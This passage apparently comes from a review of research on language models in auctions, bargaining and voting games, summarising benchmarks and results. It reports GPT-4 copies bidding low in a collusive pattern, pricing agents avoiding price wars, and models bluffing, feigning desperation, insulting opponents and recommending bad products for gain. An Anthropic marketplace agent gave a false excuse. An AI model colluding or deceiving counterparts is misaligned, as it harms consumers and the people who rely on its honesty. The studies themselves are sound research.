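Each model had to write a short plan before bidding, and Zhu and colleagues analyzed 21,990 of these plans. In second-price auctions, the most common type of plan used reasoning suited to first-price auctions. One from GPT-4o began, "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win." When a plan named an amount, that amount's correlation with the actual bid was between 0.97 and 0.99, so the mistake was usually already in the plan.

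After the model read that its bid decides whether it wins, not what it pays, its bids improved, but none of the 600 plans it wrote repeated the point. Asking it to consider worst cases raised the share of plans that discussed them from 2% to 43% but hardly changed the bids. So although a plan is a good guide to the bid that follows, it doesn't reliably show whether an intervention has worked. The plans are also short and may not reveal everything that went into the decision.

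### Newer models and a misleading description

Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Given the standard description of a second-price auction, the models erred by an average of only 3 cents. Many of the models' plans included a proof that bidding one's value is the best strategy.

Then the researchers used the "price to win" description, in which the highest rival bid sets a price and anyone who bids more wins and pays it. The rules are the same, but the words "second-highest" no longer appear. Sonnet 5's average error rose from $0 to $8.70, and Gemini's rose from $0.12 to $2.24. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected. Sonnet 5 had often treated the auction as a first-price auction, correctly derived the equilibrium for that format, and bid two-thirds of its value. The average value was $24.50, so bidding a third below it produces an error of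 about $8.

Small reasoning models also sometimes pass over the best bid even when the values in their own reasoning rank it first. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) reports this in auctions where the winner pays their own bid and the model receives the estimates it needs, so finding the best bid on a menu takes only arithmetic. The models' wrong answers tended toward the highest bid on the menu. The test itself caused some of the apparent errors. Phi-mini scored 42% when the test harness asked for an answer before closing the model's reasoning block, and 84% when the harness closed the block first.

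### Budgets, learning and changing demand

Bidding up to an item's full value can be a mistake when a bidder has a limited budget for several items. Suppose a bidder has 100 to spend on two items worth 80 and 90, and rivals will bid up to 75 for the first and 50 for the second. Buying the first makes a profit of 5 but leaves only 25, which is too little for the second. Skipping the first and buying the second makes a profit of 40.

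*Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is* (2023) introduced AucArena, an early test of this kind of planning in which models with fixed budgets bid on a series of items in open ascending auctions. *Shachi* (2025) describes AucArena's standard setting as three bidders and ten items, with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as rivals. Some later tests combine bidding with other skills, such as bluffing and bargaining in *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026).

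*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models in a harder market called Bazaar. The model is a seller competing with three simple programs that adjust their prices after every win or loss. In each of about 80 rounds, it offers a product and a price to 24 customers. A customer takes the best offer and pays its price, so this is a first-price auction with buyer and seller reversed. The model has to learn what each customer wants, and half of the customers change their preferences midway without warning.

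| Seller | Profit | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extra-high effort | $2,976 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | $2,614 | 78% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | $1,936 | 76% |
| Simple learning program | $1,426 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | $266 | 36% |

Gemini won more customers than Claude but charged them too little. A simple program that only tracked which offers won beat six of the eleven models at their basic settings. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had improved fastest before the customer's preferences changed, but afterward their win rates fell to about 19 percentage points below their peaks. Both models responded to their losses within a few rounds, but then settled on one new hypothesis about the customer's preferences and kept adjusting within it.

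Ahmed and colleagues stress that even the best model earned less than a third of the profit possible in hindsight. That standard is very demanding because it assumes the seller knows the rivals' offers. In the three-bidder example above, a perfect bidder with a value of 80 earns an average profit of 17.1. Someone who could see the rivals' bids and barely beat them would average 35.6, so perfect play would earn only 48% of the hindsight profit.

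GPT-5.4's pricing improved with more reasoning, although they report that it went from losing too many customers to charging too little. The profit it missed through low prices fell from about $4.45 to $3.50 per win. The total rose from $3,054 to $5,058 because it won more than twice as many auctions.

### Low bids in repeated auctions

When the same bidders meet repeatedly, bidding far below the single-auction equilibrium may be a good strategy. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 compete in 300 consecutive first-price auctions for an item that was always worth the same amount, *v*, to both. After each auction, the bidders learned whether they had won and what bid would have been enough to win. In a single auction of this kind, both bid *v* in equilibrium and earn nothing, because at any noticeably lower price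 each could gain by slightly outbidding the other.

The researchers ran 24 such series in March 2024, using each of two prompts for half of them. Both prompts told the models to maximize long-run profit and try many strategies. One added that higher bids are more likely to win, and the other that lower bids lead to lower payments. With the reminder about winning, the models bid close to *v* and earned an average of 0.006*v* each per auction. With the reminder about payments, they often bid well below *v* and earned 0.115*v* each. Together they earned 0.23*v* per auction, so the winner paid about 77% of the item's value on average.

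A test that scored distance from the single-auction equilibrium would rate the second group as worse bidders, although they earned about 19 times as much. Suppose an item is worth 10 to each of two bidders, both bid 5, and a coin toss breaks the tie. Each then averages 2.50 per auction. If one bids 5.01 instead, it earns 4.99 in that auction, a gain of 2.49. But if the other responds by bidding 10 from then on, the first bidder loses the 2.50 it would have averaged in each later auction. Low bids can therefore be an equilibrium of the repeated game if the bidders expect to keep meeting, though the seller earns less.

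Fish and colleagues did not show that GPT-4 bid low for this reason, and it may instead have followed the hint about lower payments. They have better evidence from their main experiment, in which two models set prices for competing products. Of 239 sentences in the models' plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When the researchers inserted such a sentence into a model's plans, the model set higher prices. When they repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, between the competitive level of 1.47 and the 1.92 that a monopolist would charge.

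## How well do models bargain?

Two sides in a bargain have to agree on the terms themselves, whereas the rules of an auction determine who wins and what they pay. If the two sides fail to agree, there is no deal. Researchers measure what each side gained, because many different prices can be an equilibrium and they usually can't mark one as correct, as they can with a bid.

### Measuring a deal

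A side's walk-away value is the worst price it should accept, because at any worse price it would be better off with no deal. Suppose an item costs a seller 40 and is worth 100 to a buyer. The difference, 60, is the surplus, which is the most the two can gain together. At a price of 65, the seller gains 25 and the buyer gains 35. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a test of honesty in bargaining, measures the seller's advantage as the seller's gain minus the buyer's, which here is −10.

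Efficiency is the share of the available surplus that the two sides obtain. When they trade a single item, any price from 40 to 100 is fully efficient, because the price only moves money between them. With several goods, a deal can waste surplus. In the basic version of Albayaydh and Zhao's test, two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. The first agent values A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the second has the opposite values. If each takes all of the good it values more, each gets 200, for a total of 400. Splitting both goods evenly looks fair, but it gives each agent 150, for a total of 300, so it is only 75% efficient.

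Researchers also report the deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement. These measures can rank models differently. Imagine three agents in the first agent's position, each with its own habit:

| Agent's habit | Deal rate | Average joint gain | Agent's own average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits both goods evenly | 100% | 300 | 150 |
| Trades all of B for all of A | 80% | 320 | 160 |
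| Demands all of A and 40 units of B | 70% | 252 | 168 |

Each agent ranks first on one measure. The averages count a failed negotiation as zero. Some studies average only completed deals, which would raise the third agent's average gain to 240.

Accepting a deal below one's walk-away value is a clearer error. A seller who takes 35 for an item that cost 40 loses 5, and could have avoided the loss by refusing, whatever the buyer was thinking. *Project Vend* (2025), a report by the AI company Anthropic, describes how the company's staff goaded a version of Claude that ran a small office shop into selling them products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

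### How models divide the surplus

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, an early test of price bargaining in which GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 played three bargaining games. In one, a seller with a cost of 40 met a buyer willing to pay up to 60, and neither knew the other's figure. GPT-4 was the best buyer, paying about 41 on average and so getting about 19 of the possible gain of 20. Most pairs of models settled below the midpoint of 50, so the models generally did better as buyers than as sellers. This was partly because GPT-3.5 misread its goal as selling for exactly 40 in 20% of its sale games.

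In another game, each player started with 25 units of one resource and 5 of another and had to maximize its total resources. GPT-4 won 76% of its decisive games against Claude 2.1 when it moved second, and Claude won 72% when Claude moved second. Claude's average payoff when moving second was higher, however, at 2.45 compared with GPT-4's 1.38. Bianchi and colleagues found GPT-4 offering 10 units of its plentiful resource for 3 of the scarce one to "diversify", which lowered the total it was supposed to maximize.

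Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *GLEE*, collected more than 80,000 games between 13 models, and also had 3,405 people play against models. In their bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value with each delay. This is one of the few bargaining problems with a single theoretical answer, provided that the players know each other's cost of delay and the game has no fixed end. Suppose that waiting a round multiplies the first player's payoff by *δ*₁ and the second player's by *δ*₂. Let *x* be the share the first player keeps when proposing, and *y* the share the second keeps when proposing. Each proposer offers just enough to make the other willing to accept now:

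1 − *x* = *δ*₂*y* and 1 − *y* = *δ*₁*x*, so *x* = (1 − *δ*₂)/(1 − *δ*₁*δ*₂).

If both discount factors are 0.9, so that each player loses 10% per round of delay, the first player gets 53%. If the first player loses 5% per round and the second loses 20%, the first gets 83%, because the second has more to lose by waiting.

Shapira and colleagues score each game on efficiency, fairness and the player's own gain. Fairness is 1 − 4(*p* − ½)², where *p* is the first player's share, so an even split scores 1. The 83% split scores only 0.56, although it is the equilibrium. They also score fairness as 1 when the players reach no agreement, so two models that never made a deal would have perfect fairness and zero efficiency.

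No model was best in every role. Among the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained the most as the second player in the division game, Llama 3.1 405B as a seller, and Mistral Large as a buyer. Which model did best also depended on the opponent. Mistral Large was a poor first player overall but did better than any other model against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In the division game, people did better than every model when they played first and worse than every model when they played second. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned. The correlation between the first player's opening offer and its final payoff was 0.63 when a model opened against a person and 0.18 when a person opened against a model. People also earned less than every model when haggling over a price. All the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

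Two later studies suggest that stronger models divide the surplus more consistently. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), o3 kept 44 to 50% of the surplus as a buyer and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 42 to 48%, whether the item was worth a little or a lot to them. Weaker models' shares varied more. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested three OpenAI models on supply contracts. Tripling the margin between cost and retail price hardly changed efficiency but raised the buyer's average share from 39.9% to 52.7%. GPT-5.2's division stayed fairly stable, while those of GPT-5-mini and especially GPT-4o-mini shifted toward the buyer. Testing a weaker model at a single margin could therefore give a misleading picture of how it bargains.

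### Finding trades that help both sides

When a deal covers several issues, each side can give up what it values less. *LLM-Deliberation* (Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this. It used scoreable games, a format from negotiation courses in which several parties each have a secret score sheet with points for every option on every issue. Researchers can then add up what a deal is worth to each party. Albayaydh and Zhao report that models of GPT-4's class showed meaningful negotiation reasoning without being given examples, and that this carried over to variants of the game. They also cite a later reproduction as a warning that such results can depend on the model and the setup.

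Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Game-theoretic LLM*, used a two-player game in which the players talk about how to divide some books, hats and balls. Each player's point values are secret, and all the items together are worth 10 points to each. The researchers chose 44 hard cases in which the players wanted similar things. The best possible joint score averaged 12.48:

| Players | Deal rate | Joint score |
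|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 11.11 |
| Two copies of o1 | 75% | 8.82 |
| Two copies of GPT-4o | 64% | 7.14 |
| Two people (crowd workers) | 68% | 6.64 |
| Two copies of Claude 3 Opus | 48% | 5.70 |

GPT-4o made fewer deals than people but had a higher joint score, so the two measures disagree here too.

The researchers then gave the models a workflow, a fixed procedure for negotiating. The model lists the point values its partner might have. It then proposes the division that is best for itself among those that could be envy-free, meaning neither side would prefer the other's share. If the partner refuses, the model gives more weight to values that would explain the refusal and proposes again. When both sides used the workflow, every negotiation ended in a deal and joint scores rose to between 12.1 and 12.3.

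A partner without the workflow can exploit it. These are the average scores of the first and second player:

| Model | Neither uses it | Only the first uses it | Only the second uses it | Both use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.55, 5.57 | 4.88, 6.57 | 6.39, 5.70 | 5.93, 6.16 |
| GPT-4o | 2.80, 4.38 | 3.66, 6.18 | 5.75, 4.14 | 5.93, 6.25 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.68, 3.02 | 5.09, 5.53 | 4.86, 4.57 | 5.82, 6.50 |

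In all six pairings where only one player used the workflow, the player without it earned more. A player using the workflow looks for divisions that both sides would find fair, while the other player is free to push for more.

A player can still be better off using the workflow, even if its partner earns more. Against a partner without it, Opus as the first player scored 5.09 with the workflow and 2.68 without. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a clear reason to drop it, since as the first player it scored higher without the workflow whatever its partner did. Hua and colleagues conclude that two copies of Sonnet face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both drop the workflow and end up worse off. That conclusion seems to rest on a misprint. Their payoff table gives the second player 5.07 when only that player uses the workflow, but their results give 5.70, which matches the joint score they report. With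 5.70, the second player does slightly better by keeping the workflow (5.70 against 5.57), so in equilibrium only the first player drops it. But a difference of 0.13 points over 44 cases could easily be chance.

The workflow also treats refusals as sincere. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that a partner could mislead it about what the partner wants by refusing good offers on purpose.

Albayaydh and Zhao's JSON message protocol is a simpler aid. With it, every two-agent negotiation ended in a deal. The efficiency of completed deals rose from 76.1% to 83.5% for Llama 4 Scout, but barely changed for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, from 75.3% to 75.8%.

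Adding the researchers' message checker reduced the standard deviation of Llama 3.1 8B's efficiency from 15.2 percentage points to 8.3. Albayaydh and Zhao report this effect in both models, but Llama 4 Scout's standard deviation fell only from 6.6 to 5.8, which could be chance with 30 negotiations per condition. In a harder task, three agents had six rounds to agree on who would do each of five jobs. They succeeded in only 1 of 24 attempts, perhaps partly because of how the researchers set up the task.

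### Do stronger models get better terms?

The contract game by Shadarevian and colleagues tests newer models. Two players with private values negotiate a contract with four issues. They can use non-binding messages, warranties and escrow (money held back until a condition is met). Ten models played 36 paired deals.

Models that placed higher in the researchers' card-game ranking tended to earn more for themselves (a rank correlation of 0.82). They also tended to produce larger joint gains, but that correlation was weaker (0.54) and, with only ten models, could be due to chance. The evidence that stronger models bargain better is therefore clearer for claiming value than for creating it. The five weaker models made all but one of the deals in which a player accepted less than its walk-away value.

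The ranking within the stronger group is less certain. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 had the highest ratings in the contract game, and Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.5 had the lowest. The other six were close together, and each model played only about seven pairs. As in the card games, the ratings subtract the partner's payoff from the model's own. A deal worth 30 to each side adds nothing, while one worth 20 to the model and 5 to its partner adds 15. This is suitable for a contest between models, but a person who wanted a good contract would prefer the first deal.

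The best evidence involving real people and goods comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then traded for them in an online marketplace for a week, with a budget of $100 per person and without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

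All the agents in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. The company also ran three parallel markets whose deals nobody carried out. In two of them, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. People with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. All three differences are statistically significant, and the price differences are large compared with the median price of $12. One buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

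Stronger models therefore got better terms, although this is one comparison within one family of models. Anthropic notes that the price differences may be overstated if Opus was better at finding promising trading partners, a useful skill but a different one from haggling.

The people represented by Haiku did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals almost exactly as people represented by Opus did (4.06 and 4.05, where 4 means an even deal). Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices set by people who gave that instruction.

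### Bargaining with hidden money

In Cattle Trade, published by Müller and Müller in May 2026, four players collect sets of four matching animal cards. They bargain without words and use one supply of money for both auctions and bargaining over 50 to 60 turns. Sets are worth from 10 for chickens to 1,000 for horses. A player's final score is the total value of their sets multiplied by the number of sets, so three sets worth 1,250 in total (3,750 points) beat two sets worth 1,800 in total (3,600 points).

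On each turn, a player either auctions a new card or challenges an opponent who has a matching animal. The auctioneer can sell to the highest bidder or keep the card by paying that bidder the same amount. In a challenge, the player offers money cards face down. The opponent can take the money unseen and give up the animal, or make a hidden counteroffer. If the opponent makes a counteroffer, the two swap their money, and the higher offer wins. If the offers are 60 and 50, the winner pays a net 10 for the card. If both players hold at least two of the animal, the challenge is for two cards.

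Some money cards are worth zero, so three face-down cards could be worth 150 coins or nothing. A player who bluffs with only zeros pays nothing if the opponent accepts, but loses to any counteroffer above zero.

Müller and Müller ran 242 games with seven inexpensive models and three rule-based programs. The models had the rules and an instruction to maximize their expected score, with no strategic advice. These figures come from 98 of the games:

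| Player | TrueSkill rating | Points per coin spent | Hidden offers accepted | Offers that were pure bluffs | Auctions with a bid it couldn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1 | 1.77 | 36% | 9% | 0% |
| *TrackerAgent* | 28.7 | 1.55 | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28.0 | 1.46 | 32% | 7% | 0.35% |
| *SetRaceAgent* | 27.3 | 1.46 | 35% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4 | 0.80 | 44% | 16% | 0.43% |
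| DeepSeek V3.2 | 23.9 | 0.70 | 45% | 17% | 0.49% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.6 | 0.74 | 29% | 15% | 0.47% |
| *EconomyAgent* | 22.1 | 0.78 | 15% | 31% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.8 | 0.69 | 26% | 16% | 0.87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.5 | 0.23 | 51% | 26% | 1.20% |

Gemini 3 Flash won 73% of its four-player games, where equal players would each win 25%. TrackerAgent, a program that remembers which cards have appeared and estimates how much money each opponent has, ranked above six of the seven models. The models saw the same events but made less use of them.

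How often a player bluffed was a poor guide to its skill, since the two best models bluffed least but TrackerAgent bluffed often. Choosing the right opponent matters more. Gemini 3 Flash bluffed against opponents who had run out of money and could not outbid it, and offered 500 coins or more to rich opponents with valuable animals. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite once challenged for a goose while holding no money cards, and lost to a counteroffer of 10.

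Overpaying less was not enough to win. Müller and Müller scored each winning offer by dividing the smallest offer that would have won by the amount offered. An offer of 100 that beats 30 scores 0.4, because 40 would have been enough. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano had the best scores, about 0.4, but finished near the bottom. TrackerAgent and SetRaceAgent overpaid more but finished much higher, because they spent their money on cards that completed sets.

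Müller and Müller conclude that disciplined spending is associated with success more strongly than any single skill. Part of that association is built in, because they measure spending by points per coin, which includes the final score. None of the programs bid more than it had, which would have been a clear mistake. Raising one's own leading bid is harder to judge. DeepSeek once raised its bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds with no rival, but the programs often raised their own bids.

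The ranking reflects bidding and collecting as well as bargaining. All the models ran at low reasoning effort, and Sonnet 4.5 played only 14 games, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest models could do.

### When false claims pay

In most negotiations, players can also gain by misleading each other. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, the buyer and seller name prices at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Suppose the item cost the seller 40 and the buyer bids 100. The seller gets 70 by asking for 40 and 90 by asking for 80. Asking for 80 is riskier, because there would be no trade if the buyer bid only 75. Asking for 80 is ordinary bargaining, but a seller who claims that the item cost 80 is lying to get the same result.

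The persuasion game by Shapira and colleagues shows how much a lie can be worth. In each round, a seller knows whether a product is good and sends the buyer a message. The price is 1, and the seller earns 1 whenever the buyer buys. Suppose half the products are good, a good one is worth 1.2 to the buyer, and a bad one is worth nothing. A seller who recommends only the good products makes a sale in half the rounds. If the seller also recommends a fifth of the bad ones, five in six recommended products are good, and the buyer's average gain from following the advice is

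⅚ × 0.2 − ⅙ × 1 = 0.

The buyer loses nothing on average by following the advice, and the seller makes a sale in 60% of rounds. This policy is the best one for a seller who can commit to it in advance, and a reputation built over many rounds can serve a similar purpose to commitment. An honest seller earns a sixth less than one who uses the policy. A model that worked out the policy but refused to use it would get the same score as one that never thought of it.

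People earned more than every model in this game, both as sellers and as buyers. Human sellers may have been more willing to mislead, or just more persuasive when telling the truth. Buyers made worse decisions when sellers could write freely than when sellers could only send a yes-or-no recommendation. With repeat buyers whose values the seller knew, the share of good products they bought was 13.6 percentage points lower when sellers wrote freely, and the share of bad products they bought was 12.7 points higher.

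Bianchi and colleagues tested false emotions by telling GPT-4 to pretend to be desperate and beg. This raised its payoff by 20% against an ordinary copy of GPT-4. When they told it to be cunning and insult its opponent in a game about dividing $100, it won 82% of the games that didn't end in a tie. But more negotiations failed, so its average payoff stayed at about $49, the same as without the instruction.

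A low score can also come from conceding too easily. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) argues that training for politeness and cooperation leads models to concede when they should be looking for a buyer willing to pay more. Unlike refusing to deceive, this is a strategic weakness, because a seller can keep looking without lying.

Researchers could separate the two by running the same negotiations with and without messages. If a model falls behind only when players can talk, its use of language explains the gap, and researchers could then test it again after telling it that bluffing is allowed. Prompts often leave this unclear, an example of the wider problem of unclear objectives. Counting false statements would not be enough to measure bluffing, because some serve no strategic purpose. In Anthropic's marketplace, for example, one agent said it had replied late because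 it had been busy moving into a new home.

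## Do models vote strategically?

Unlike a bargain, which each side can refuse, a vote can impose a result on people who opposed it. A sincere voter votes for their favorite option, while a strategic voter will choose another if that is likely to get them a better result, given how others are likely to vote. Very few experiments test whether language models can vote strategically, and many studies of models as voters measure something else.

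### Nine voters and three candidates

Suppose nine people rank three candidates:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | A | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under plurality voting, each person votes for one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. If everyone votes sincerely and A gets 4 votes, B gets 3 and C gets 2, A wins. C's two supporters like A least, so they do better if they both vote for B, who then wins 5 to 4.

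They have to switch together, though. If only one does, A and B tie at 4, and if ties go to A, A still wins. Both outcomes are then Nash equilibria, because neither voter gains by changing their vote alone, whether both are voting for C or both for B. In a large election, one ballot hardly ever changes the winner, so almost any pattern of votes is an equilibrium.

Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Trembling toward Duverger*, narrow this down by assuming that voters see a poll and allow for a small chance that anyone else will vote differently from it. Each voter compares ballots in the most likely situations where their own vote would matter, which usually involve the two leaders. For three candidates, they prove that if voters start by voting sincerely and the runner-up is at least two votes ahead of the third candidate, then after one poll everyone votes for whichever of the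 two leaders they prefer. This guarantee doesn't cover the nine-voter example, where B leads C by only one vote. In some close races, voters keep reacting to each other's changes and never settle.

A different voting rule can solve the problem that C's supporters face. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers each of those ballots to the voter's next choice. If everyone votes sincerely, C is eliminated first, both of C's ballots go to B, and B wins 5 to 4.

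But now one of A's supporters can gain by voting strategically. If that voter ranks C, their least favorite, first and A second, each candidate has 3 first-choice votes. If the tie-breaking rule then eliminates B, B's ballots pass to A, who beats C by 6 to 3.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, shows that this difficulty is general. Suppose voters may rank the candidates in any order, the rule picks one winner without using chance, and at least three candidates could win. Then either one voter is a dictator, whose favorite always wins, or a voter can sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking. With only two possible winners, majority voting gives nobody a reason to vote against their favorite. The theorem doesn't establish how common these situations are or how easily a voter could recognize one.

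### What a test needs

Researchers testing for strategic voting have to specify what each result is worth to the model, because otherwise they can't tell a strategic vote from an unusual preference. The model also needs some information about the other votes. Suppose a voter values C at 10, B at 8 and A at 0. The voter thinks a vote for B has a 10% chance of changing the winner from A to B, while a vote for C has a 5% chance of changing the winner from A to C. If the ballot makes no difference otherwise, a vote for B is worth 0.8 on average and a vote for C is worth 0.5, so the voter should vote for B. If B were worth only 3, a vote for B would be worth 0.3, and the sincere vote for C would be better.

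*Strategic Voting in Heterogeneous Electorates*, an experiment with people, set the value of the second choice at either 3 or 8. When participants had information about the other voters, those whose favorite ranked third voted strategically more often than the rest.

The model's ballot must also have a real chance of changing the result, and the sincere and strategic votes must differ in some elections. Sincere voting must be best in others, because otherwise a model that always abandons its favorite would look like a skilled strategist.

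*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark that most closely matches these requirements. Its 600 elections each have five voters and three to five candidates, and they cover five voting rules. The prompt gives the model its true ranking of the candidates, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. Since there are at most 120 possible ballots, a program can try every one and record which ones improve the result for the model. Half of the elections have at least one such ballot.

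For example, a model might rank C first, B second and A third in a plurality election where two other voters choose A and two choose B. If ties go to A, a sincere vote for C elects A, and a vote for B elects B. The benchmark counts the vote for B as a successful manipulation and a vote for A as a failed one. If three of the other voters chose A and one chose B, no ballot could help the model, and a vote for B would count as a needless manipulation. The benchmark gives an unreadable ballot the same result as a sincere one, so unreadable ballots can't make a model look strategic.

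Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report results only for simple baselines, not for language models. Random ballots improved the result in 22% of the elections where improvement was possible. The rate ranged from 13% under Borda voting, which gives points for each place in a ranking, to 30% under instant-runoff voting. The researchers found no earlier peer-reviewed study that measured how often language models find ballots that improve the result. They plan to test four model configurations with four prompts, one of which reminds the model that honest voting matters.

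Two details of the plan could distort the results. Voters submit a full ranking even under plurality, where only the first choice counts, so a model that swapped its second and third choices would be counted as a manipulator even though the swap had no effect on its vote. Replies are also limited to 256 tokens (roughly 200 words), which leaves little room to work through an instant runoff.

### Votes on a single proposal

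The best recent data on models voting with known payoffs come from a simpler, yes-or-no vote. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of a model represent three groups and told each copy to maximize its own group's payoff. One copy proposed a plan, and all three voted on it. Under the unanimity rule, a single no vote gave every group a fallback payoff.

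In the final experiment, with Qwen3-Next-80B, the voters approved all 37 plans that helped everyone. Each of the other 83 plans would have reduced one group's points, and that group's representative always voted no. These votes were correct, but they aren't evidence of strategic voting, because with only two possible outcomes the sincere vote is also the best one. The prompts also compared each voter's payoff under the plan with its payoff under the fallback, and the model had already passed a screening test that included rejecting bad offers.

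Choosing a proposal requires more foresight, because the proposer has to predict the votes. The model did this badly. In one game, the options were:

| Plan | Proposer's group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested by the second group | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered by the proposer | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another available plan | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The second group vetoed the offer, so the proposer's group got 41. The third plan in the table would have passed and given the proposer's group 57. Over 60 games, the proposer offered a plan that helped everyone only 6 times. Two of the four options always did, so choosing at random would have produced about 30 such offers. When the prompt listed how many groups each plan would help, the number rose to 31, but only 14 of those offers were the proposer's best plan among those that could pass. Ali tested only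 one model this way, a version of Qwen that answers without extended reasoning, so stronger models may well do better.

The voting rule also made a large difference in an earlier set of games with GPT-4.1. When the groups' interests conflicted, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, each at one group's expense, while 2 passed under unanimity.

Voting on a proposal becomes harder when a rejection leads to another proposal. In the Pirate Game, the most senior pirate proposes how to divide 100 gold coins. In the usual version, the proposal passes if at least half of the pirates accept it. Otherwise, the proposer is thrown overboard and the next in rank makes a proposal. When two pirates remain, the senior one can take everything, because their own vote is enough to pass the proposal. When three remain, the most junior should therefore accept a single coin, since they would get nothing in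 the next round. *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 frequently voted incorrectly in a game with ten pirates. This is evidence of poor foresight in an old model, and it is unclear whether current models make the same mistakes.

### Models that imitate voters

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) examines whether models vote as people do. In an earlier experiment, 180 students in Zurich voted on which of 24 city projects to fund with 60,000 Swiss francs. GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 70B voted on the same projects using four kinds of ballot: approving any number of projects, choosing exactly five, distributing 10 points, and ranking five.

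When GPT-4 chose five projects, its picks had an average overlap score of 0.18 with those of individual students, where 1 means identical choices. That is roughly one and a half shared projects, compared with about one for random choice. Describing the student's interests in the prompt raised GPT-4's score to 0.30, or a little over two shared projects, and LLaMA-2's from 0.14 to 0.21.

The researchers also compared the overall project rankings from the four ballots. The average correlation was 0.81 for people, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2. LLaMA-2 often handed out more than the permitted 10 points. Consistency is desirable if the aim is to represent someone's preferences, but it doesn't measure strategic skill, since a strategic voter may have good reason to vote differently when the rule changes.

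Yang and colleagues did not design their study to test strategic voting. They asked models to make sure their votes reflected their preferences, and gave them no payoffs or information about the other voters. The models' choices also changed with the order in which the options were listed, which is another reason not to interpret a surprising vote as a tactic.

### Voting to expel a suspect

Models have cast many more votes in hidden-role games, where some players secretly work against the rest. In the version of Werewolf that Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) built for *WOLF*, two of the eight players are werewolves, and each knows who the other is. Each night they choose a victim. Each day the survivors talk and then vote on whom to expel, and a player is expelled only by a majority. The villagers win by expelling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up at least half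 of the remaining players. One villager, the Seer, can check a player's role each night, and another, the Doctor, can protect someone.

Strategic voting matters in this game too. Suppose a villager is almost sure that Carol is a werewolf, but nobody else suspects her and the vote will be close between Alice and Bob. If Alice is more likely than Bob to be a werewolf, the villager should vote for Alice. A score based on votes for actual werewolves would count this vote as a mistake if Carol was a werewolf and Alice was not.

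In 100 games between language models, the werewolves won 70, the villagers won 10, and 20 ended without a winner. The villagers would win about 23% of games if they expelled someone at random every day and the Seer and Doctor did nothing. The comparison is rough because of the unfinished games and the special roles, but there is no sign in it that discussion and voting helped the villagers. Other players' average suspicion of werewolves was 53%, compared with 48% for ordinary villagers and 61% for the Doctor. The villagers therefore had little reliable information to vote on, and we can learn little from their losses about how well they would have used it.

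*AvalonBench* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) measures players' beliefs separately from their wins. In Avalon, a leader proposes a team for a mission and everyone votes publicly on whether to approve it. Team members then secretly support or sabotage the mission. The good side needs three successes in five missions, but it still loses if the evil Assassin then identifies Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil. Merlin therefore has a reason to vote strategically. The benchmark's simple Merlin program rejects every team that includes an evil player, and the researchers note that an alert Assassin could easily recognize it from its votes.

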